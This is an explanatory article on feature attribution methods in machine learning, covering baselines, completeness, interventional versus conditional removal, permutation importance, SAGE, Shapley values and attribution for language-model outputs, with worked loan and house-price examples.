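# Feature attribution: how it measures feature importance and why it is called outcome-oriented

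## What a feature attribution is

Feature attribution is a family of methods that explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation gives weights to sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and to the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then judge whether to rely on the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the settings where people use such scores.

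### Scores for the inputs of a function

In feature attribution, a trained model is a function f that takes in features and returns an output. Features are the model's input variables, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel, or the presence of a word in a document. The output here is a single number, such as a price or the probability of one class. If an input has n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), then an attribution of f(x) is a list of n numbers, one attribution score per feature.

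*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds to this definition that the scores are always relative to a baseline, a reference input that is compared with the input being explained. The paper's reason is that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Someone who blames a crash on ice, for example, is imagining the same road without ice. For networks that recognise objects in photographs, the paper suggests an all-black image as the baseline.

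Bilodeau and colleagues define a feature attribution method as any function that takes a model, a baseline and an example and returns scores. The baseline can be a whole distribution of inputs. This definition is so permissive that a procedure returning zero for every feature of every model would satisfy it. It specifies only the form of the output, so further requirements are needed to judge whether one set of scores is better than another.

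The most common of these is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), calls it "the closest the field has to a universal target". The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives an example in which a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a flat, and the baseline is its average prediction of €310,000. The nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. These scores sum to −€10,000, the difference between the two predictions, rather than to the €300,000 itself, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret them.

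The word "attribution" has a second use in machine learning. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) contrasts feature attribution with training data attribution, which traces a prediction to influential training examples. A feature attribution may highlight the stripes in a picture of a zebra, but it doesn't show which training pictures the model learned about stripes from.

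### Local, global and post hoc

The flat's scores are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. Global scores summarise a model's behaviour over a dataset, and they can differ from local ones. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) shows this with a model that has to learn which points on a plane fall inside a right-angled triangle. Over the whole dataset the two coordinates matter equally, and a global method correctly gives them equal scores. But near either of the two shorter sides, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both coordinates contribute only along the hypotenuse and at the corners.

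Their second illustration uses a classic dataset of iris flowers. The model separates the species *Iris versicolor* from *setosa*, which has smaller petals, and *virginica*, which has larger ones. Petal size matters in both cases but in opposite directions, so averaging signed scores over all the flowers could cancel much of it out. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that a feature that matters globally may be irrelevant to a particular prediction, and one that decides a particular prediction may hardly matter overall.

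Feature attribution is usually also post hoc, meaning that it explains a model after training without changing it. The alternative is a model that people can follow directly, such as a small decision tree, where the path from root to leaf explains the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, argue that a general post hoc method is practical because an organisation can switch to a better model of a different type without its staff having to learn a new kind of explanation.

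Feature attribution does not change the model, so the scores also reflect the model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier relied on accidents of the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

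Sarpong and Commey reserve the word "interpretability" for the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Feature attribution scores do not make an opaque model, such as a deep network, any more interpretable in this sense.

### The case with an agreed answer

There is one kind of model for which attribution is close to uncontroversial. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

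f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Let mᵢ be the mean of feature i over the dataset. The score of feature i is then

wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

The model's average output is b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ. Subtracting this from f(x) cancels the constant b and leaves a sum in which each term contains exactly one feature. Each feature's attribution is its own term, and the attributions add up to the whole difference between f(x) and the average output.

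Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4. If both features have a mean of zero, an input with x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3 receives the scores 1 and −1. These contributions cancel, so the output is 4, the same as the average, and the output alone does not show that either feature contributed.

The score also differs from the weight. Suppose a lending model gives income a positive weight, so a higher income raises the output for every applicant. An applicant who earns less than average still gets a negative income score, because the score measures how their income changed this prediction compared with an average income.

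Even here, the choice of baseline is a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners often inspect the product wᵢxᵢ, which is the same score with a baseline of zero instead of the mean. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the version with means by assuming that the features are independent. They give b as the starting point to which the scores are added, but this is correct only if the terms wᵢmᵢ sum to zero. In general, the starting point is the average prediction. Once the baseline is fixed, little disagreement remains, and Bilodeau and colleagues observe that most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models.

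*Shapley Values* says the answer is easy because the model is linear, but a weaker condition is enough. A given change in one feature must have the same effect whatever the values of the others. The output is then a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, and each feature's score is the height of its curve at the actual value minus the curve's average height. The curves can have any shape. When the condition fails, the features interact, and the output no longer splits into terms that each depend on a single feature.

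### A loan score with an interaction

Take a lender whose model scores applicants by the formula

score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB

A is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the applicant has missed no payments. The lender also records C, which is 1 if the applicant has a home phone, but the model does not use it. The last term, the interaction, adds 30 points only when A and B are both 1.

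| Steady income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score, whatever the value of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 |

An applicant with all three features, (1,1,1), scores 70. The baseline is an applicant with none of them, (0,0,0), who scores 10. An attribution that satisfies completeness must therefore distribute the 60-point difference among the three features.

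The home phone gets no credit because it doesn't change any applicant's score. Steady income has its own term worth 20 points, and a clean payment record has one worth 10. The remaining 30 points come from the interaction between the two, which the linear recipe does not cover. Steady income has no single effect in this model, since it adds 20 points for someone who has missed payments and 50 for someone who has not.

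One could split the 30 points evenly, for totals of 35 for steady income and 25 for a clean record. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued for equal shares in their 2010 paper, reasoning that an interaction would not exist without every feature involved in it. But steady income alone is worth twice as much as a clean record alone, so someone might reasonably divide the 30 points in the same proportion, which gives totals of 40 and 20. The split could also depend on which came first. If the applicant already had a steady income when she cleared her payment record, that last step took her from 30 points to 70, and the clean record seems to account for 40 of the 60. If the order were reversed, steady income would account for 50.

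All these divisions add up to 60, so completeness does not determine which one to use. Examining the model more closely would not help either, because we already know its whole formula. Listing the 30 points as a separate item for the pair would be accurate, but the explanation would no longer be one number per feature.

### Where the methods came from

An early method for explaining single predictions of arbitrary classifiers varied one feature at a time. In *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) scored each feature by how far the prediction moved, on average, when they varied that feature alone. This fails when features can stand in for one another. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both values appear irrelevant. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications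 with interactions of subsets of feature values*, therefore examined every subset of the features, which takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of features. They divided the credit for each interaction equally among the features involved. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that this rule yields the Shapley value, a 1953 solution from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and proposed a sampling method to reduce the computation. In the same period, Baehrens and colleagues instead used the gradient, the rate at which the predicted probability changes as each feature changes slightly.

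Deep image networks then prompted new attribution methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to pixels to produce saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one input. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share one additive form and proposed SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates the wide adoption of the Shapley approach to their paper and the accompanying software. Also in 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues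 introduced Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

Much of this work starts from the linear model and tries to extend its way of measuring importance to nonlinear models. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear class score and then approximate the network by a linear function near one image. Sundararajan and colleagues treat gradients as the natural counterpart of linear weights, and LIME fits a linear model. These methods extend the linear case in different ways, and researchers have not agreed on which extension is right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, report that there is still no consensus on what a correct explanation is, and argue that the usual formal requirements, including completeness, are too restrictive.

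In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey go further, writing that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They argue that every method defines importance through choices. These may concern what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, the path between the two, which nearby inputs count, or what quantity is passed back through a network. Their smallest example is the product x₁x₂ at the input (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each feature. With the baseline (1,0), it assigns 1 to the second feature and 0 to the first. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid because they come from different comparisons.

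The loan score behaves the same way. If we compare the successful applicant with someone who has a steady income but has missed payments, their scores differ by only 40 points. The two applicants do not differ in income, and the model ignores the phone, so the attribution assigns all 40 points to the clean payment record.

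## Choosing the output to explain and simulating a missing feature

The loan applicant's scores changed when we compared her with someone else. Choosing the comparison is one of several decisions made before dividing credit among the features. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses these decisions to sort 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and covering parts of an image. All 26 remove features from a model and measure what changes. They differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and whether they summarise the results as a score for each feature or as a selected subset.

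The decisions are largely independent. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a longer version of the paper, builds more than 60 new methods by recombining options from existing ones.

The first two decisions together define a value function v(S), which is the chosen output when only the features in the set S are known. In the loan model, with the all-zero applicant as the baseline, v is 10 when nothing is known, 30 when only the steady income is known, and 70 when the income and the clean payment record are both known. A separate step turns these values into one score per feature, usually by averaging each feature's effect on v over the different orders in which features can become known (the Shapley value).

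### Explaining a prediction or its error

Most of the 26 methods explain the prediction itself. If F(x_S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, the value function is simply

v(S) = F(x_S)

A method can also explain how wrong the prediction was. That requires the true outcome y and a loss function ℓ, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome:

v(S) = −ℓ(F(x_S), y)

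The minus sign gives helpful features positive scores.

A feature can have the largest score in an explanation of a model's prediction and still turn out to be harmful in an explanation of its accuracy. Suppose the flat from the previous section, which the model priced at €300,000 against an average of €310,000, later sells for €340,000. The ban on cats contributed −€50,000 to the prediction, the largest contribution of any feature in either direction. With only the park and the floor area known, the prediction would have been €350,000, an error of €10,000. Adding the ban raises the error to €40,000.

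Averaging the loss over a dataset gives a global value function:

v(S) = −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)]

Here E is the average over all cases, and the capital letters stand for a randomly drawn case and its outcome. This measures how well the model predicts with the features in S.

The best-known score of this kind is permutation importance. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, trace it to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests and to a later version for any model by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. The procedure measures a model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that each case receives some other case's value, and measures the error again:

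PIⱼ = E[ℓ(f(X with feature j shuffled), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Some software reports the ratio of the two errors instead. Dandl and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on German credit data and found that shuffling applicants' bank account status multiplied the model's classification error by about 1.18, the largest effect of any feature.

*Boosted decision trees* (2022) points out that if two variables are correlated and only one is shuffled at a time, the model can still get the information from the other, so both receive low scores. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, addressed this by introducing SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE). SAGE uses the same dataset-wide value function but computes it for many subsets of features, and gives each feature its Shapley value. The scores add up to the total reduction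 in the model's error from using its features. A SAGE score is also the average, over the dataset, of the scores that explain the loss on each case, although calculating it that way would take more computation.

### A noise feature

The choice of output matters most for a feature that a model has learned by accident. Suppose someone uses least squares to fit a linear model to a small number of house sales. One column records a coin toss as +1 or −1, with each value appearing equally often. By chance, the toss correlates with the sale prices, so the model gives it a weight of 3, in thousands of euros.

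Every prediction then moves by €3,000 in one direction or the other because of the coin. An attribution of the prediction is right to report this, since the model really does use the coin. On new sales, however, the toss has nothing to do with the price. How the coin scores depends on what we ask:

| What the score explains | Score of the coin toss |
|---|---|
| One prediction | +3 or −3 |
| Squared error on the training data (permutation importance) | +18 |
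| Squared error on new data (permutation importance) | 0 |
| Squared error on new data (SAGE) | −9 |
| Squared distance from the model's own full prediction | +9 |

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error on the training data by twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, on average. Here that is 2 × 9 × 1 = 18. On new data, the original tosses predict the outcome no better than shuffled ones, so shuffling doesn't change the error. SAGE gives the coin a negative score because the model's predictions are worse than predictions that average out the coin. The last row replaces the true outcome with the model's full prediction, another option in the framework of Covert and colleagues. The coin helps reproduce that prediction, whether or not it is correct.

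Dandl and colleagues therefore recommend computing error-based importance on test data. They add that explanations based on predictions, such as Shapley values, differ less between training and test data. For the same reason, an analyst who ranks features by the average size of their prediction scores would not notice that the coin is useless. Comparing permutation importance on the two datasets would show that it is. *Boosted decision trees* treats a variable that is important only in the training data as a possible cause of overfitting.

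### When the output is a written answer

Choosing the output to explain is more complicated for a language model because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The selected token then becomes part of the input for the next step.

One option is to explain a single token. Another is to explain the whole passage through its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the logarithm of this product as the quantity to attribute:

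log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, so its total probability is 0.4. If deleting a document from the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.05, the total falls to 0.04 and its logarithm falls by about 2.3. The answer stays the same, and the model only recomputes its probability. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures the effect of deleting parts of the context in this way, but averages the log probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. For a fixed answer, averaging changes the scale of the scores but not their order. The paper's second measure has the model write a new answer without the deleted parts and compares the meaning of the two answers.

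Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies which question they answer. His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is why "noir" came next, the French words before it deserve credit because they make an adjective likely. If the question is which word of the prompt led to "noir", the answer should be "black". To get that answer, one keeps the French words in the input but gives them no credit.

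Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions, using Integrated Gradients and a model called OLMoE. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. Someone looking for the source of an invented fact in a summary might conclude from such a result that the source document hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Excluding the earlier output also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, where 1 would mean they were identical.

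Even for a single output token, the ranking of prompt tokens depends on whether the method explains the output token's logit, probability or log-probability. When Nguyen explained the same tokens on all three scales, the resulting rankings had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Unlike its logit, a token's probability also depends on the logits of all its competitors, so a word in the prompt can raise the probability just by making the alternatives less likely. These figures come from a single attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may not hold for long texts.

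Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain the probability of a whole response. The score of a prompt token is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

For the denominator, they fill the gap with each token in the vocabulary in turn, compute the probability of the original response each time, and average the results, weighting each by the filler's probability given the rest of the prompt. A language model only predicts forwards, so they calculate the weights with Bayes' rule. They multiply the filler's probability given the text before the gap by the probability of the text after the gap given the filler, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

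A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one example, a small Llama model was given a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for its launch date, but its reply was muddled. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, and the model favoured a token that would have turned the word into something like "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model coherently answered 1997. They tested only seven prompts, on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the example shows a possible use of the scores but not how often they help.

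### Three ways to make a feature missing

Shilpika and colleagues had to decide what an unknown token is, and every removal method faces the same problem. A method can leave a document out of a prompt, but most models need a value for every feature. Such a model can't score a loan applicant whose income field is blank, so the method has to fill in a value.

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline b. Write x_S for the known values and S̄ for the remaining features. Then

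v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄)

Common baselines are zeros, the average of each feature, grey pixels, or a blurred copy of the image. Covert and colleagues note that blurring doesn't remove all the information, since a mountain is still visible in a blurred photograph.

A fixed baseline also gives a score of zero to any feature that already has its baseline value, even if changing that feature would change the output. For example, a loan applicant with a clean payment record but no steady income scores 20. She would have scored 70 with a steady income, but compared with the all-zero applicant, her income contributes nothing because it is already 0.

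The interventional value function replaces the single baseline with values from the whole dataset:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

This method holds the known features at their actual values, fills in the others from randomly drawn cases, and averages the outputs. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the resulting Shapley values equal the average of the scores from using each case in turn as a fixed baseline. The paper prefers the name "marginal" because the method intervenes on the numbers that enter the program, not on anything in the world.

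The conditional value function draws the missing values only from cases that match the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose half of all loan applicants have a steady income, and 80% of these have a clean payment record, compared with 20% of the others. We know only that one applicant has a steady income. Interventional removal draws payment records from all applicants. Half of these records are clean, which gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50. Conditional removal draws records only from applicants with a steady income, which gives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62. The conditional result is 12 points higher because applicants with a steady income are more likely to have a clean record.

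The interventional and conditional rules agree if features are independent, but otherwise they generally don't, even for a linear model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1,1,1), with every feature averaging zero. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3, the same as in the linear recipe, however strongly the features are correlated. The conditional rule shifts credit between correlated features. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and all three features follow a normal distribution, the conditional scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

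### One model, two answers

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the disagreement with a very simple case. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The input to explain is (1,1).

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
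| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. With interventional removal, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when x₂ is 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. With conditional removal, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1.

Averaged over the two orders in which the features can become known, the attributions are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ with interventional removal, and 0.25 for each with conditional removal. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the prediction and the average.

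Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional answer wrong because the model never uses x₂. But the interventional answer also has a problem, because computing its value of 0.5 for x₂ requires evaluating the model at (0,1), an input that never occurs. This does no harm here because we know the formula.

A different model, −99x₁ + 100x₂, gives the same output as f on every input that can occur: 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1). Its interventional scores at (1,1) are −49.5 for x₁ and 50 for x₂. These scores describe the formula correctly, but they mostly reflect what the model would return at (0,1) and (1,0), which is 100 and −99. The conditional scores are still 0.25 for each feature.

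### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, mainly argue against interventional removal on the grounds that, when features are correlated, filling in values from other cases produces combinations that were not in the training data, and a neural network can behave unpredictably on them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the attribution method removes pixels by blackening them, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

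Frye and colleagues also tested how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five highest scores. With interventional removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Interventional removal did worse because mixing features from a point near 0 with features from a point near 1 creates an outlier, so it was comparing outliers with other outliers.

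This is strong evidence that interventional scores can fail to answer the user's question, which here is why the model flagged this point and not the normal ones. But the test probably makes conditional removal look better than it would in practice, because the researchers had generated the data and could sample from the exact conditional distributions. With real data, someone has to estimate them. The obvious way, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) considers, is to average the model's output over the cases in the dataset that match the known values. But if nobody else in the dataset has exactly the applicant's income, she is the only match, and income alone appears to determine the whole prediction. If her value for every feature is unique, each feature appears to determine the prediction by itself, and all of them receive equal credit whatever the model computes.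 Frye and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate the missing values or the value function, so that model's errors affect the explanation.

Interventional scores can also conceal a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier research that concealed reliance more deliberately, by taking models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race and altering their behavior only on unrealistic inputs. The interventional scores then assigned that feature no importance,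 although the models still relied on it for every realistic input.

The second case is more damaging than the first. Its score is misleading because the model does use race for real people. In the first case, a score of zero may correctly indicate that the network doesn't read the sex column, since the network could have made the same predictions from other columns correlated with sex.

### The case for interventional removal

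Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. In the world, income and payment history may depend on each other, but the program's inputs are the causes of its output, and we can set each of them to any value. To find out how much an input matters, they argue, we should change it and leave the others as they are, as the interventional value function does. On this view, a spliced input is an experiment on the program and doesn't have to describe a possible person. This is a good answer to the complaint that the inputs are impossible, but it doesn't remove the worry about −99x₁ + 100x₂, whose scores depend on outputs that no user will ever see.

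The objection that conditional removal credits unused features also applies to real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed conditional scores for those features and body mass index, which was not an input to the model. Body mass index received credit because it is correlated with the other features, whose scores shrank. Adding a column to the table can therefore change a conditional explanation even when the model stays the same. SAGE has the same property because it uses conditional removal. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE gives most features some importance, which makes the list of important features too long to be useful.

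Defenders of conditional removal regard this as an advantage. Frye and colleagues say their scores measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, wherever that information enters. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and notes that some researchers want to credit features that act only through others. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a lender's decisions correlate with race even though race is not an input. *Explaining by Removing* also argues, on theoretical grounds, that conditional removal is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

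Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they give an example for each option. For interventional removal, they used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their average values one by one, starting at the top. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. That result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The example still illustrates the practical point that an applicant who changes a feature the model doesn't use will get the same decision as before.

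For conditional removal, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores revealed more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also assigned importance to the ignored genes. However, switching to a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes brought a similar benefit with interventional scores. So a biologist can deal with the correlations when choosing the model, without using conditional removal.

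The two rules answer different questions, and I would not expect further experiments to show that one of them is correct in general.

The difference matters in practice when the correlations in the data break down. If x₂ stops matching x₁, the model f = x₁ will still depend only on x₁. A user could predict this from the interventional scores of 0.5 and 0, but not from the conditional scores of 0.25 each. Conditional scores are enough for a user who only wants to know which facts about a case go together with its prediction in data like the past data.

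### Staying closer to the data

Permutation importance shares the weakness of interventional removal. Shuffling a column of heights while leaving the weights in place creates people two metres tall who weigh 40 kilograms. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, keep the procedure and add a statistical test that detects when such unrealistic cases have made the scores unreliable. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, want to replace unrestricted shuffling with alternatives such as shuffling that accounts for the other features and synthetic "knockoff" columns that imitate the correlations in the data.

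Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and make realism part of the definition. For them, an attribution is valid only if it comes from the unmodified dataset, which rules out LIME and the usual ways of computing SHAP. Their own method, DFAX, removes nothing. It takes the model's predictions for a dataset and scores a feature by how typical its value is of the predicted class:

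score = p(value | predicted class) − p(value | all other classes)

The method does not need to query the model again once it has the predictions, so unrealistic inputs cannot affect the result. Li and Ting report that the method was faster and more effective than existing methods in tests on ten datasets.

DFAX doesn't settle the dispute, however. When x₂ always equals x₁, both features receive a score of 1, so DFAX also credits the feature that the model doesn't use. And because it scores one feature at a time, it can miss interactions. For example, if a model outputs 1 when two independent fair coin tosses differ, heads is equally common in both classes for each coin, so both coins score zero even though together they determine the output.

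*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds causal knowledge instead. Suppose that education affects income and that a lender's model uses both. Interventional removal misses the part of education's influence that passes through income, because it fills in income without regard to education. Conditional removal includes that part, but it also gives income credit for something it did not cause, because people with high incomes are more likely to have a good education. The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to separate causal links, such as those from education to income and from education directly to the model's output. This avoids both problems but requires already knowing which features cause which.

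## Dividing the output among the features: leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME

A value function gives an output for every set of features, but an attribution needs one number per feature. Take the loan applicant with all three features and compare her with an applicant who has none. If A is the steady income and B the clean payment record, the values are

v(∅) = 10, v(A) = 30, v(B) = 20, v(A and B) = 70

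Adding C, the home phone, to any of these sets does not change the set's value. Two methods can agree on all these values and still give the applicant different scores.

### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out starts from the full set of features N, removes one feature and records the drop:

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Steady income scores 70 − 20 = 50, the clean record scores 70 − 30 = 40, and the phone scores 0. Occlusion applies the same rule to the pixels of an image by covering one patch at a time. Covert and colleagues also put permutation importance in this group, but it measures the change in error over a dataset instead of the change in a single prediction.

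Leave-one-out needs only one evaluation per feature plus one for the full input, and each score is a real difference in the model's output. An applicant with a clean record who loses her steady income does fall from 70 points to 20. But the scores add up to 90, and there are only 60 points to explain. Income's 50 points consist of its own 20 plus the whole 30-point interaction, and the record's 40 consist of its own 10 plus the same 30, so the interaction is counted twice. An interaction among three features would be counted three times. Starting from the baseline and adding only one feature gives scores of 20 and 10, which leave out the interaction.

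When features can stand in for each other, as in the earlier "1 OR 1" example, leave-one-out gives too little credit instead of too much.

### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value adds the features one at a time, from none to all, and credits each with the change it makes on arrival. Because the changes depend on the order, it averages over every order:

| Order of arrival | Steady income (A) | Clean record (B) | Home phone (C) |
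|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 0 |

Income is added before the record in half the orders, so its score is the average, (20 + 50)/2 = 35. The record's score is (10 + 40)/2 = 25. Each row adds up to 60, so the two scores do too.

With d features, the general formula is

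φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. For income, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for the record alone, 1/6 for the phone alone and 1/3 for both. The corresponding changes are 20, 50, 20 and 50, which again average to 35.

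### The axioms and what they assume

The usual argument for this rule is that it is the only one with four properties, a result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). In feature attribution this is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** if two features make the same change to every set that contains neither, they get equal scores.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the value of any set gets zero.
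- **Additivity:** if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

The loan model shows how the properties determine each feature's share. Additivity lets us treat 20A, 10B and 30AB as separate value functions. In the first, only income matters, so it gets all 20 points by the null-player property and efficiency. For the same reason, the record gets all 10 points of the second. In the third, income and the record play identical roles, so by symmetry they get 15 points each. The totals are 35 for income, 25 for the record and 0 for the remaining feature. The same argument works for any model, because every value function is a sum of terms like these.

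Each alternative division breaks one of the properties. Leave-one-out breaks efficiency, and always adding income first, which gives 20 and 40, breaks symmetry. Splitting the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, which gives 40 and 20, breaks additivity, because the division of the same 30 points then depends on what else is in the model.

These properties are clearly appealing when people are sharing money, but as requirements on an explanation they involve substantial assumptions. Efficiency assumes that explaining a prediction means dividing a fixed total with nothing left over, which rules out a separate entry for the interaction. Symmetry assumes that nothing outside the value function is relevant. A lender may know that a steady income allows people to pay on time, or that an applicant can change one feature and not the other, but neither fact can affect the split.

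Even for the null-player property, which looks safest, the way a method removes features determines which ones count as null. In the earlier example, where x₂ duplicates x₁ and the model uses only x₁, the shares of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 under interventional removal but 0.25 each under conditional removal.

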